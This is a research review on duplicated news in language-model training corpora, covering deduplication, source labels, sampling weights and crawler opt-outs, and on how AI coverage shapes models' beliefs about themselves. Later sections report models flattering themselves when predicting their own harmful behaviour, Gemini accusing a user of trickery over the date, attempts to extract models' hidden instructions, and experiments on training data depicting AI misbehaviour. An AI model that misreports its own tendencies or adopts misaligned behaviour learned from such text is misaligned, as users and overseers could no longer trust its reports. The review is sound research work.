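This comparison doesn't settle how copied news affects models, for two reasons. The eight benchmarks tested common sense, school science and general knowledge, but not recent events. The models also trained on only 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, so a page with 100 captures would appear in the sample fewer than twice on average. A full training run would repeat it far more often, so the comparison may understate the harm from leaving repeats in. Penedo and colleagues similarly showed in a simulation that most of the duplication in a corpus doesn't appear in small samples.

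A trial on a narrower collection had the opposite result. *Primus* (2025) selected 1.21 billion tokens of cybersecurity text from FineWeb, and deduplication reduced them to 0.23 billion. A model trained on the deduplicated text did significantly better on cybersecurity questions than one trained on an equally large sample with the duplicates left in. Updating a model with a small news collection is probably closer to this case than to FineWeb's. Leftover duplicates seem to matter less in large general corpora. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found many in its own finished corpus, with no apparent harm to benchmark scores.

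Removing duplicates within each snapshot also reduces the weight of reprints on different sites, but only partly. Suppose the crawler captures each page in one snapshot out of five, and the detector finds every copy. In each snapshot, the chance of capturing at least one of the agency's 12 bridge stories is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%, while the chance for each of the two independent reports is 20%. Over many snapshots, the budget framing would make up 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.20 + 0.20), or 70%, of the documents about the vote. That is less than the 86% without deduplication, but far more than the 33% if duplicates were removed across all snapshots. The state-media pages that Li and colleagues found in FineWeb averaged 3.8 captures across about a hundred snapshots, so the real capture rate may be lower than one in five, which would bring the share closer to 86%.

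Several recent corpora again remove duplicates across snapshots, but keep a record of what they remove. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 1,000 languages, removed near-duplicates across all snapshots in each language and stored the size of every cluster. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) merged identical texts from 26 crawls of German university websites, which reduced 786 million documents to 111 million. It kept each text's addresses, capture times and number of captures, so later users can see where and how often the text appeared.

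### Which copy survives

Reprints in a cluster may have nearly the same text but different URLs, headlines and printed dates. Most pipelines keep one document from each cluster and discard the rest.

| Copy kept | Where | Likely survivor of the 12 bridge stories |
|---|---|---|
| Most recently crawled | The Japanese corpus, WanJuan-CC, Olmo 3 | A copy on a site that still admits the crawler |
| Random | FineWeb | The agency's own page one time in 12 |
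| Longest | The Swedish news archive in *Reading the News* | An uncut reprint, perhaps with local additions |
| Earliest published | The news stream of Metales and colleagues | The agency's page or an early client's |

In *WanJuan-CC*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) list reprinted articles among the duplicates they set out to remove, and they gave priority to the newest snapshots, including for reprints. Keeping the newest capture makes sense when all the captures come from one address, because the latest is the most likely to include corrections. For reprints on different sites, the crawl date shows only when the crawler last visited, so the newest capture may not be the corrected one.

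This rule could work against publishers that block crawlers. If the newspaper that first ran a story blocked Common Crawl in 2023, its last capture is from before the block. An aggregator that still allows the crawler may have a capture from 2025, in which case the pipeline deletes the newspaper's page and keeps the aggregator's. The remaining page may also carry the aggregator's later publication date. The paper on the Japanese corpus, which kept few of its older pages, doesn't report how many of the remaining pages had replaced a copy on another site.

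Keeping the earliest published article comes closer to keeping the original. In the copy chains that Metales and colleagues found, the earliest article was most often on the site of a news agency such as Reuters, or on a client's site carrying agency material. But the rule depends on publication dates, which are often missing or wrong in web corpora.

None of these papers compares models trained with different rules for choosing which duplicate to keep. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that deduplicating the Pile moved models' effective cutoff further into the past.

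### What hashing misses

Metales and colleagues made copies of 200 news articles to measure how many their detector missed. They edited one set as a client newspaper might, removing the dateline, agency credit and first line, and cutting the last 30% of each article. The detector linked 92% of these reprints to their originals. They also had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite all 200 articles in new words while keeping every fact, name and number. The detector linked none of these 600 rewrites to their originals. The median similarity to the original was 0.81 for the reprints and no more than 0.06 for the rewrites.

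Pipelines that compare whole documents would probably catch fewer of the reprints. The detector compared only the first 2,000 characters, so cutting the end of a long article did not affect the result. Over the full text, the similarity between such a reprint and the original would be at most about 0.70, as with the shortened bridge story.

Deduplication therefore shifts weight from reprints to rewrites. If six of the bridge story's 11 copies are rewrites, they make up half of the 12 documents based on the agency's report. After a hashing detector merges the original with the five close reprints, the rewrites make up six of the remaining seven. The removed pages belong mostly to newspapers licensed to print the story, while the remaining pages are more likely to belong to content farms.

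To catch rewrites, Metales and colleagues looked for new information instead of shared wording. Their entity-novelty test collects the names, places, dates, amounts and quotations in each article. If E(x) is the set of these items in article x, the novelty of a later article r compared with an earlier one o is

N = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

The numerator counts the items in r that aren't in o. The test flags r as a copy if its novelty N is below 0.4. A rewrite of the bridge story with ten items, one of them new, has a novelty of 0.1, so the test flags it. A report that also names an engineer, an inspection date and a repair estimate, and quotes three residents, might have six new items out of ten. Its novelty would be 0.6, so the test wouldn't flag it.

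| Later article | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 74% |
| Journalist's article based on the same source | 17% (11 of 63) |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% (1 of 100) |

The test is good at detecting machine rewrites that keep the original's names, and it rarely flags an independent report as a copy. It misses most articles that journalists base on a shared press release or agency story, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. It also doesn't measure what an article says about the names, so a report that a minister confirmed a claim could get the same score as a report that the minister denied it.

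General-purpose models that compare meaning have a different weakness. They turn each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The models that Metales and colleagues tried rated independent reports of an event almost as similar to the original article as rewrites of it. A developer who set one of these models to catch most rewrites would also delete many independent reports, including the two that compete with the agency's account of the bridge.

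None of the methods reliably separated journalists' derivative articles from independent reports. Measuring the overlap of five-word runs worked best, because some derivatives kept long passages from their source. It ranked a derivative as more copy-like than an independent report 90% of the time, compared with 61–76% for the models that compare meaning and 61–63% for the entity tests. But all these pairs scored far below the usual threshold for a copy.

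### Detectors trained on newspaper reprints

A detector can learn the difference between a reprint and a separate report if it trains on examples of both. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* describes NEWS-COPY, a dataset of 27,210 American front-page articles published between 1920 and 1977. For four of the days in the dataset, student assistants checked every article and grouped those that came from the same original, however much a newspaper had shortened it. They did not group separate reports of the same event or updated versions of a story.

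These reprints were much harder to recognize than the ones Metales and colleagues made. Two copies of the same story shared on average only 23% of their five-word sequences, partly because newspapers had shortened the story and partly because software had misread the scanned pages. At a similarity of 0.23, FineWeb's settings would catch about one pair in 9,000.

Emily Silcock and colleagues trained a neural network to give copies of an article similar embeddings and to keep other articles apart, including many that looked alike. They scored each method by how well its groups matched the assistants' groups, from 0 for random grouping to 100 for a perfect match. Hashing scored 73.7 and the trained network scored 91.5. Adding a second network, which processed the two articles in each likely pair together, raised the score to 93.7 but was slower. A general-purpose network of the same kind, not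 trained on reprints, scored only 70, so the advantage over hashing came from the training examples, not from using a neural network.

The network also worked on modern web articles, finding 323,913 groups of copies in about 13 million RealNews articles, while hashing found 30,844. The gap is partly due to the strict threshold the team set for hashing after a looser one produced many false matches. When the team checked samples of the groups that only one method had found, 20% of the network's groups and 44% of hashing's were wrong. Many of the network's errors were updated news stories, so a developer who used it to remove duplicates could delete a correction along with the copies. The team didn't test the network on language-model rewrites, which were not yet widespread.

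Embedding a news collection takes a manageable amount of computing time. Computing embeddings for 10 million articles took under nine hours on one graphics processor. At that speed, one processor would need about seven weeks for the 1.36 billion articles in CC-News and about 25 years for the 252.6 billion documents that Olmo 3's pipeline started with. Comparing the embeddings takes extra time, which grows with the square of the number of articles. A developer could limit this by comparing only news articles published within a few days of each other, since most reprints appear quickly.

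### Copy counts as a sign of importance

Deleting copies also deletes information about which stories editors thought were important. After perfect deduplication, an agency's report of a major earthquake counts no more than its report about the bridge, so models could learn less about the earthquake. Llama 3.2 likewise accepted fewer true claims when given only one report per copy chain.

For *FineWeb2*, Penedo and colleagues tested whether copy counts are useful for choosing training text. They measured how much text their quality filters rejected at each cluster size, meaning the number of copies of a document. In most of the languages they checked, the filters rejected more of the documents with no copies or a great many than of those in between. They then repeated documents according to cluster size, a step they call rehydration. The cluster size with the lowest rejection rate got ten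 repeats, sizes with a rejection rate above the average got one, and the rest fell in between. This generally improved benchmark scores, even in languages where deduplication alone had done little.

So moderate copying is a sign of quality, at least as filters and general benchmarks measure it. But repeating the document kept from each cluster brings back the imbalance that deduplication removed. If clusters of 12 got the full ten repeats and single documents got one, 10 of the 12 documents about the bridge vote would use the budget framing, or 83%, compared with 86% without any deduplication. Penedo and colleagues also describe an earlier scheme by Tang and others, which repeats a document with 5 to 100 duplicates five times. That would make the share five of seven, or 71%.

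The number of reprints is evidence that an event matters, but not that the agency's explanation of it is right. A developer could use the number only to measure importance, by giving the event a total weight based on all its copies and dividing that weight equally among the independent reports. The bridge vote would keep the weight of 14 documents, and each of the three reporters' accounts would get a third of it. This requires telling independent reports from articles that share a source, the task on which the detectors tested on modern news did worst.

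## Trials of source labels, source weights and blocklists

Developers often can't tell from the text of two articles about the bridge vote whether they came from one reporter or two. But Common Crawl also records each page's web address, so developers have three more remedies. They can put the address before the text during training, give some sites more weight than others, or leave sites out. All three treat a page according to the site that published it, even when the page is a reprint of another newsroom's reporting.

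### Training with the address in front of the text

Ordinary pretraining discards the address. With a source label, the model sees a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" and then the page, and the loss covers only the page:

loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | label, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of the page. The model can use the label to predict the text, but it doesn't learn to predict the label itself. It could learn to predict "to save money" on pages labelled with one newspaper's address and "because it was unsafe" on pages labelled with another's.

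In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested source labels on general web text with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their method, MeCo, uses the site's name as the label and drops all labels for the last 10% of training so that the model also works without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten general tests after 160 billion tokens, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third.

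The labels worked just as well when Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, so the model apparently benefited from knowing which pages came from the same site. But the 12 copies of the bridge story would have 12 different labels, with nothing to link them. A label naming the agency would link them, but the developer would first have to trace each copy to its source.

Real site names in prompts did affect the model's scores. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model had therefore linked addresses to kinds of text, but not necessarily to accuracy, since a trivia site also contains many questions with short answers.

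Later tests found narrower benefits. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, put full web addresses before 90% of the documents in a sample of FineWeb-Edu. After 60 billion tokens, their model matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without labels, but only when the prompt included five solved examples. Without examples, the final scores were nearly equal, at 46.9% with labels and 46.7% without. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* also describes similar results from *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used invented grammars and found that labels could worsen results when prompts were short. A user's brief question about the bridge is closer to the tests without examples.

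Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi couldn't reproduce MeCo's gain either. Their version scored the same as ordinary training, possibly because they used different data, models and test software.

Part of the benefit of labeling a page with its full address comes from what the address indicates about the page's subject. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 46.7% without labels, 47.2% with the site's name alone, 46.9% with only the part of the address after the name, and 47.7% with the full address. The part after the name often summarizes the page, and on a news site it may repeat the headline. A detailed score for educational quality raised the average to 47.3%, but adding it to the address brought no further gain.

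*KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) replaced the address with three labels chosen by a small language model: the kind of source, the kind of content, and how long the information stays valid. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the trained model scored 36.6% without labels in the prompt and 40.4% with labels chosen to suit the test. But dropping the source label from training lowered the average score across tests only from 53.48% to 53.43%. The label was also too coarse to rank news outlets, because a respected newspaper and a content farm could both count as "Media".

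At least one large model has been trained with such labels. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes placing the content type, language, domain and source before each training text, mainly to make training more efficient. Six months earlier, the media literacy benchmark *The SMeL Test* (2025) had described pretraining documents as undifferentiated text without such information.

### A trial on real news

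Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested source labels on NOW, a collection of online news from many countries. They trained models on 41.9 billion tokens from it, with or without each article's web address, country and continent. They asked the models 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. They paired each question with two countries, and a model passed if its preference between the two answers shifted toward the correct one for each country.

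Every prompt in the main comparison named the country, so at each model size only the training labels differed. With 1 billion parameters, the pass rate was 6.0% without training labels and 7.8% with them. With 3 billion, it was 21.4% without labels and 24.1% with them. The labels helped, but much less than the increase in model size did.

Labeling articles with their web address alone gave nearly all the improvement in predicting news text. The labels couldn't make up for missing coverage, since leaving a continent's news out of training hurt the model's predictions about that continent with or without labels.

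Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that publication dates could work in the same way and help a model tell past presidents from current ones. For the bridge story, a date label could tie "last week" to a particular week if it gave the original date and not a reprint's. But their questions had two answers, each true in its own country, whereas the bridge closure has three competing explanations, and an address doesn't show which is right.

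### Learning which sources to trust

A model might learn which labels go with trustworthy text without being told. Allen-Zhu and Li looked for a similar effect in a later paper of their series, again using biographies of invented people. One eighth of the training tokens described "useful" people, whose details each appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk" about 100 million other people, so many that each appeared less than once on average. Allen-Zhu and Li then estimated how much the model had stored about the useful people.

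In experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, adding junk to the training data cut the amount of knowledge a model stored from useful biographies by a factor of up to 20. When they put a special marker before every useful biography, the amount fell only by half, although they didn't tell the model what the marker meant. They argue that adding site names such as wikipedia.org to real training data would have the same effect, because a model would learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge.

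However, the useful biographies differed from the junk in how often they recurred. Both were equally "true", and the junk never contradicted the useful biographies. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn which marker identifies text worth storing, but not that it would favour accurate text. A site that mostly carried widely copied stories might gain the same advantage even if the stories were wrong.

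A second kind of junk, closer to copied news, consisted of many variations on the biographies of just 1,000 people. It did not harm what the model learned about the people in the useful data. Rewrites of a few big stories may likewise take up little of a model's capacity. But experiments by Hernandez and colleagues and by Chudnovsky and colleagues found that exact copies can damage a model.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested trust more directly. They started with a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and trained it further in two rounds:

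1. The model saw questions and answers about famous people, with each name replaced by a random string. It also saw "definitions" that linked a string to a person. Each definition began with one of two random tags. Those with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.
2. The model saw definitions of new strings, some with each tag, but no questions about them. This time, all the definitions were correct.

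The model then answered questions about the new strings more accurately if their definitions had the first tag. It had learned more from the source that had proved reliable. The effect was small but held up across 20 runs, and it grew when the tags were more dependable. Among Pythia models of different sizes, it was first noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

One result doesn't fit with the others. When asked directly which person a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this.

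In this experiment, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text. In the bridge example, 12 of the 14 documents blame the budget, so a newspaper that correctly blamed safety could look unreliable. Copying could affect which outlets a model learns to treat as reliable, as well as which explanation it learns. The effect on outlets is a guess, since neither experiment tested it.

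Schuster and colleagues found that released models favour some kinds of source in prompts. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how often each outlet is mentioned together with the phrase "journalistic standards" in open corpora, but the counts didn't match the models' rankings of the outlets, so they don't explain the preference. The paper used open corpora because the models' own training data are secret.

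### Sampling weights and quality classifiers

A sampling weight sets how often training uses the documents in a group. If group i has nᵢ documents of similar length and weight wᵢ, its share of the training text is

wᵢnᵢ / Σ wⱼnⱼ

Suppose four of the 12 sites carrying the agency's bridge story are well-rated newspapers, four are ordinary local sites and four are content farms. The two independent reports also appear in well-rated newspapers.

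| Weighting rule | Weighted documents with the budget framing | All weighted documents | Budget framing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites equal | 12 | 14 | 86% |
| Content farms count one fifth | 8.8 | 10.8 | 81% |
| Well-rated newspapers count triple | 20 | 26 | 77% |
| Both of these rules | 16.8 | 22.8 | 74% |
| Copies of one report share a weight of 1 | 1 | 3 | 33% |

Weighting by outlet makes little difference because good newspapers print agency copy too. Tripling their weight triples the weight of four copies of the agency's report as well as the two independent reports. To reach 33% with outlet weights alone, the developer would have to give the two independent newspapers 12 times the weight of each site that carried the agency's story, which would require knowing in advance which newspapers had done their own reporting.

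Quality classifiers change the mixture less directly, by scoring text. As Fan, Hashemi and colleagues describe, FineWeb-Edu's makers had a large Llama model rate more than 400,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much simpler model to predict these ratings and kept only pages that scored at least 3. An outlet's share of the corpus therefore depends on how educational the classifier rates its articles.

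A reprint has nearly the same text as the original, so it should get nearly the same score. The filter would usually keep or remove all the close copies of the bridge story together, which wouldn't correct their balance with the other reports. A short article about a council vote may score low for educational value, so the filter could remove all 14 documents. Rewrites could score differently from the original, and fluent text from a content farm might score well, since the score doesn't measure accuracy or original reporting.

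Filters can also favour some groups' text without rating any outlet. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that C4's filters removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority identities. To check for a similar bias among news sites, an auditor could compare each outlet's share of the pages before and after filtering. The smallest outlets would be hard to assess because each has few pages to compare. Gao and colleagues found that the smallest 98% of sites in DCLM, the web corpus they mainly used, have no more than about 100 documents each. Together these sites supply 35% of the corpus's text, while 0.2% of sites supply 42%.

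### Blocking a site without blocking its text

A blocklist removes every page from the listed sites but leaves copies on other sites. The RefinedWeb corpus excluded wikipedia.org, yet Cheng and colleagues found Wikipedia pages in it that had been copied from other sites. Blocking the Pravda network's addresses would similarly leave other copies of the Russian state articles that the network republishes.

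Publishers can themselves block crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may not visit a site. Common Crawl follows the file but keeps pages it collected before a publisher changed the rules. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) therefore deleted from FineWeb-Edu every page from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. The most affected sites were mainly about news, science and health. The share of news articles in the corpus fell, and the share of personal blogs rose.

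They then searched for runs of 50 tokens that also occurred in New York Times articles. Such runs appeared in 0.354% of documents before the filtering and 0.267% afterwards, even though the filtering had removed the newspaper's own pages. Many of the remaining matches they read were republished articles. The figures don't show how much Times reporting survived, because a match can be a long quotation or an agency story that the Times had reprinted.

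Opt-outs could make copied stories more dominant. If each site blocks crawlers with probability p, independently of the others, a report on n sites remains in the corpus with probability

1 − pⁿ

If half of all sites block crawlers, the agency's bridge story, on 12 sites, has a 99.98% chance that at least one copy remains. Each of the two independent reports has a 50% chance of remaining, so there is a one-in-four chance that both disappear and leave only the budget framing. Newspapers with the same owner probably block crawlers together, which would make widely copied stories somewhat easier to lose than calculated here.

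The sites that remain may also differ in quality. Li, Haider and colleagues saw signs that, among state-funded and state-controlled media, independent outlets opt out more often, but this pattern doesn't show whether content farms block crawlers less often than newspapers do.

### What opt-outs cost a model

To measure how much respecting opt-outs harms model performance, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For a third model, they also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, which took out about another 4% of the tokens.

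| Training data | Average on ten general tests | Questions about New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 42.5% | 28.9% |
| Without sites that blocked crawlers | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| Also without the 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% | 27.3% |

Respecting opt-outs made no clear difference to general knowledge, but the model trained without the blocked sites did worse on facts from tables and lists and on claims altered to mislead. It also reproduced slightly less New York Times text. The researchers conclude that it lost some knowledge specific to the newspaper, but a 1.4-point gap on 1,000 questions could easily be due to chance.

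Medicine was the clearest exception. After 1.6 trillion tokens of training without the blocked sites, the researchers restored different groups of those sites for the last 100 billion tokens. Restoring medical sites raised the score on a test of biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%. Restoring news sites did not improve the score on questions based on Reuters articles, which was 65.1% without those sites and 64.6% with them.

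Removing the 1,158 publishers also didn't lower scores on tests of changing facts and political claims. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues think that republished articles and other sources supplied the missing information. This is plausible, since they had found republished articles in the corpus. But the model could also have learned the same facts from Wikipedia or from independent reports on unlisted sites.

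They didn't check whether each removed article still had a copy in the corpus. They also didn't train a model with those copies removed too, which would show how much the copies had contributed. The tests were also poorly suited to local news. The test on changing facts came from Wikipedia edits and the test on political claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so both favour subjects that many sites cover. A model could do well on them and still be unable to answer any questions about the bridge. None of the tests measured framing, so a model's score could also stay the same even if it learned more of its news from agency copy.

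### What developers disclose about their sources

Outsiders usually can't check which news sites a developer favoured or left out. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined the documentation of 41 open-model releases up to August 2026, some covering several versions of a model. On average, a release met 8.9 of 24 criteria from an existing transparency index. Only three gave an adequate breakdown of their pretraining data by domain, all among the 14 releases that also shared training code and data or enough detail to reproduce them. Of the other 27, which mainly shared weights, 23 stated how much data they had used but didn't adequately break it down by domain.

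Newer releases aren't reliably more open. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and counted 28 cases in which the newer model met a criterion its predecessor had missed, and 38 in which it missed one its predecessor had met. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and gave the proportion sampled from each. Its later reports give only broader descriptions or the proportions of general categories. *Olmo 3*, by contrast, gained credit for its breakdown of data by domain.

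Like the domain counts for C4, even a full list of sources wouldn't show how much of each newspaper's text came from a news agency.

### Whose judgement a source rating reflects

Weights and blocklists require someone to decide which outlets are reliable. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models judge news brands, uses ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check but calls them contested and centred on the English-speaking world. It treats them as one professional standard rather than the truth about any outlet. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about reliability ratings in general and argues that they shouldn't decide whether a model accepts a claim.

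A single rating also hides differences in accuracy within an outlet. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites earlier work on news sources which found that credibility depends on the claim. A local paper may be excellent on the city council but careless about medicine. Ratings can also mislead when the rated outlet didn't write the story. An exact copy of a Reuters story is as accurate as the original, whether a content farm or a respected newspaper reprints it.

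Plain address labels don't require ratings, since the developer supplies only the site's name and the model learns from the corpus how reliable the site is. But a claim that many sites copied looks better supported in the corpus than one that a single reporter checked, so a developer who rejects ratings as too subjective would still need a way to discount copies.

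## What coverage of AI teaches models about AI

News about AI is unusual because it describes the kind of system that later trains on it. What a model learns from this news can affect the facts it gives about AI, the company it names as its maker, and possibly how it acts.

### Old coverage and the newest system

Developers collect training data before they release a model, so the data can't include news of that model's release. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, since superseded, to pick the author of a text from a list. In one case, GPT-5 rejected the option "gpt-5" in its written reasoning because that model "isn't released yet".

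Pęzik and colleagues note that developers seldom make major updates to a finished model, partly because further training can damage its existing knowledge. A search tool doesn't always help, because the model may not detect that an answer changes over time, or the search may return incomplete results.

Nobody appears to have measured how often models name an outdated system as the newest, or how far they underrate what current systems can do. The closest measurements concern which year models give as the current one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases such as "In 2015" in OLMo 2's pretraining data, which end in 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. After both stages, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to questions about the current year averaged 2016.

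Instruction tuning moved the answer to 2023. To find out why, van Adrichem and colleagues retuned the 1-billion-parameter model on altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model gave the year as 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, it gave 2223. A chatbot's stated year therefore depends heavily on a small set of tuning examples, and a correct answer doesn't show that the rest of its knowledge is current. In another test, a model tuned to read the year from its instructions repeated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time.

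Some of the errors language models make about the date come from fine-tuning rather than old web text. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes how Google's model, with training data through 2024 and no web access, accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced this behavior in the related Gemini 3 Flash by tuning the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's tuning data. The tuned model often rejected dates in 2026 when the responses to those prompts were written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mostly accepted them when the responses were Olmo's own. Both versions were pretrained on the same web text, so that text can't explain the difference.

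Old coverage could still affect which systems a model treats as current. Suppose that news sites publish the same number of articles every month about the newest AI system, and that system A was the newest for 24 months before system B replaced it for the last six months of the corpus. Articles that call B the newest then make up 6 of 30 months' coverage, or 20%. If repeated captures also give each page a weight in proportion to its age, the share for a system that has been the newest for the last b of T months becomes

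(b / T)²

which is 4% for system B. Growing interest in AI would offset some of this. If B received three times as much coverage per month as A, its share would be 43% without repeated captures and 11% with them.

Each article about A was correct when it appeared, but text extraction often drops the date that would show this. Removing duplicates across snapshots would undo the effect of repeated captures, but not A's 24-month head start. The same arithmetic applies to claims that AI can't do something, which stay online after a later system does it.

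The calculation assumes that a model's belief depends only on document counts, and the results for the date suggest that this is somewhat too simple. OLMo 2's pretrained versions didn't give the most frequent year in their data, although the year they gave was still well before 2023.

### Models that name the wrong maker

Some chatbots identify themselves as another company's product. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested 27 models and found this problem in seven. They also collected earlier cases in which Google's Gemini-Pro called itself Wenxin, a product of the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese, and Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to accept that OpenAI developed it.

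*Just Ask* (2026) found a similar rate while trying to make 41 models reveal their hidden instructions. Eleven named a developer other than their own. Five of these named OpenAI, four Anthropic and four DeepSeek, with some naming more than one. In *STEMMA* (2026), which tested models with prompts designed to shake their account of themselves, most of the wrong answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These rates reflect persistent questioning. When Bai and colleagues simply asked "Who are you?" ten times, nine of their ten models named the right family every time. The exception, GLM-4.5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, called itself Claude in half its answers.

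Web text is one possible source of the wrong names that models give themselves. A corpus contains many more pages about ChatGPT than about a new competitor, so "ChatGPT" is a likely continuation after a sentence about being an AI assistant. iFlytek gave a similar explanation for its model Spark, saying it had learned from common datasets that included links to OpenAI's developer pages.

Training on another model's answers could have the same effect with far fewer documents. If a developer tunes a model on conversations written by Claude, and some include the sentence "I am Claude", the model learns that name in the context where users will ask for its own. *Just Ask* favours this explanation and suggests that data from prominent laboratories dominate other developers' tuning datasets.

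Li, Zhuang and colleagues compared models' outputs to test whether companies had renamed someone else's model. Models that claimed to be another model produced clearly different text from the one they named. This is good evidence against renaming, but training on a few thousand of another model's conversations could teach a model that name without making the rest of its output similar. The researchers conclude that the cause is hallucination, which describes the error but doesn't explain where the name came from.

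Training on Claude's outputs explains GLM's answers somewhat better than training on web text does, since ChatGPT presumably gets more coverage than Claude. Bai and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right. They also found that models associate good writing with a few famous families. When the ten models guessed who had written 500-word texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. About 10% of the guesses were correct, no better than chance. A reputation like this could come from news coverage, benchmark tables or other models' answers.

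The two sources also overlap, because people post conversations with chatbots online. A developer who never deliberately collected ChatGPT's answers may still have crawled thousands of them, along with reposted copies. To separate the causes, researchers could train the same model with and without these conversations, keeping ordinary news about AI companies in both training sets. They could then vary the number of copies of each conversation. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

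Developers can usually correct the name a model gives itself with little effort, whatever the source of the error. Spark had stopped misidentifying itself by the time Li, Zhuang and colleagues tested it, and they blame the errors mainly on inadequate tuning. Text from the web or from other models therefore seems to give a model a default name, which users may still see in languages or situations that the tuning examples didn't cover.

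### Generic descriptions of the self

A model that names itself correctly may still be poor at predicting its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares models' predictions of how they will act with how they do act. In one test, a model has to predict how often, in each school subject, it will abandon a correct exam answer when a user pushes back.

Blandfort and Pawar used nine such tests on 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. They scored predictions by correlation, where 1 means the predictions rose and fell in step with the measured rates and 0 means no relationship.

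| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

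A model's account of itself was thus no better a guide to its behaviour than its account of AI in general, and other models' accounts of themselves were at least as good a guide. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about "you". On average, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent.

The frontier models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were better at predicting how AI assistants behave but no better at identifying their own tendencies. In some tests there were few distinctive tendencies to identify, because all the models did poorly in the same exam subjects. But the results were also weak in tests where the models behaved quite differently from one another.

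One would expect these results if models learned about AI assistants from a shared body of text and used it to answer questions about themselves. But Blandfort and Pawar didn't trace the answers to any training data, and similar tuning at different companies could also produce similar self-descriptions.

### Training on stories about AI behaviour

If a model learns what AI systems are like from text about them, it might also learn to act that way. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, argued that training a model to predict posts about AI with bad goals could make it more likely to adopt such goals. This is the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis. (Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that conflicts with what an AI's developers or users intend.)

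Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by pretraining four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality documents. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
- The filtered model read text from which a blocklist had removed pages about AI, and pages that mentioned other intelligent machines or creatures in a negative way. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues filled the gap by repeating some of the remaining pages.
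- Two more models read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens. In one model's documents, AI systems misbehaved when the stakes were high. In the other's, they behaved well.

A blocklist can also catch pages that mention a listed term only in passing, so the 9.30% isn't the share of web text devoted to AI.

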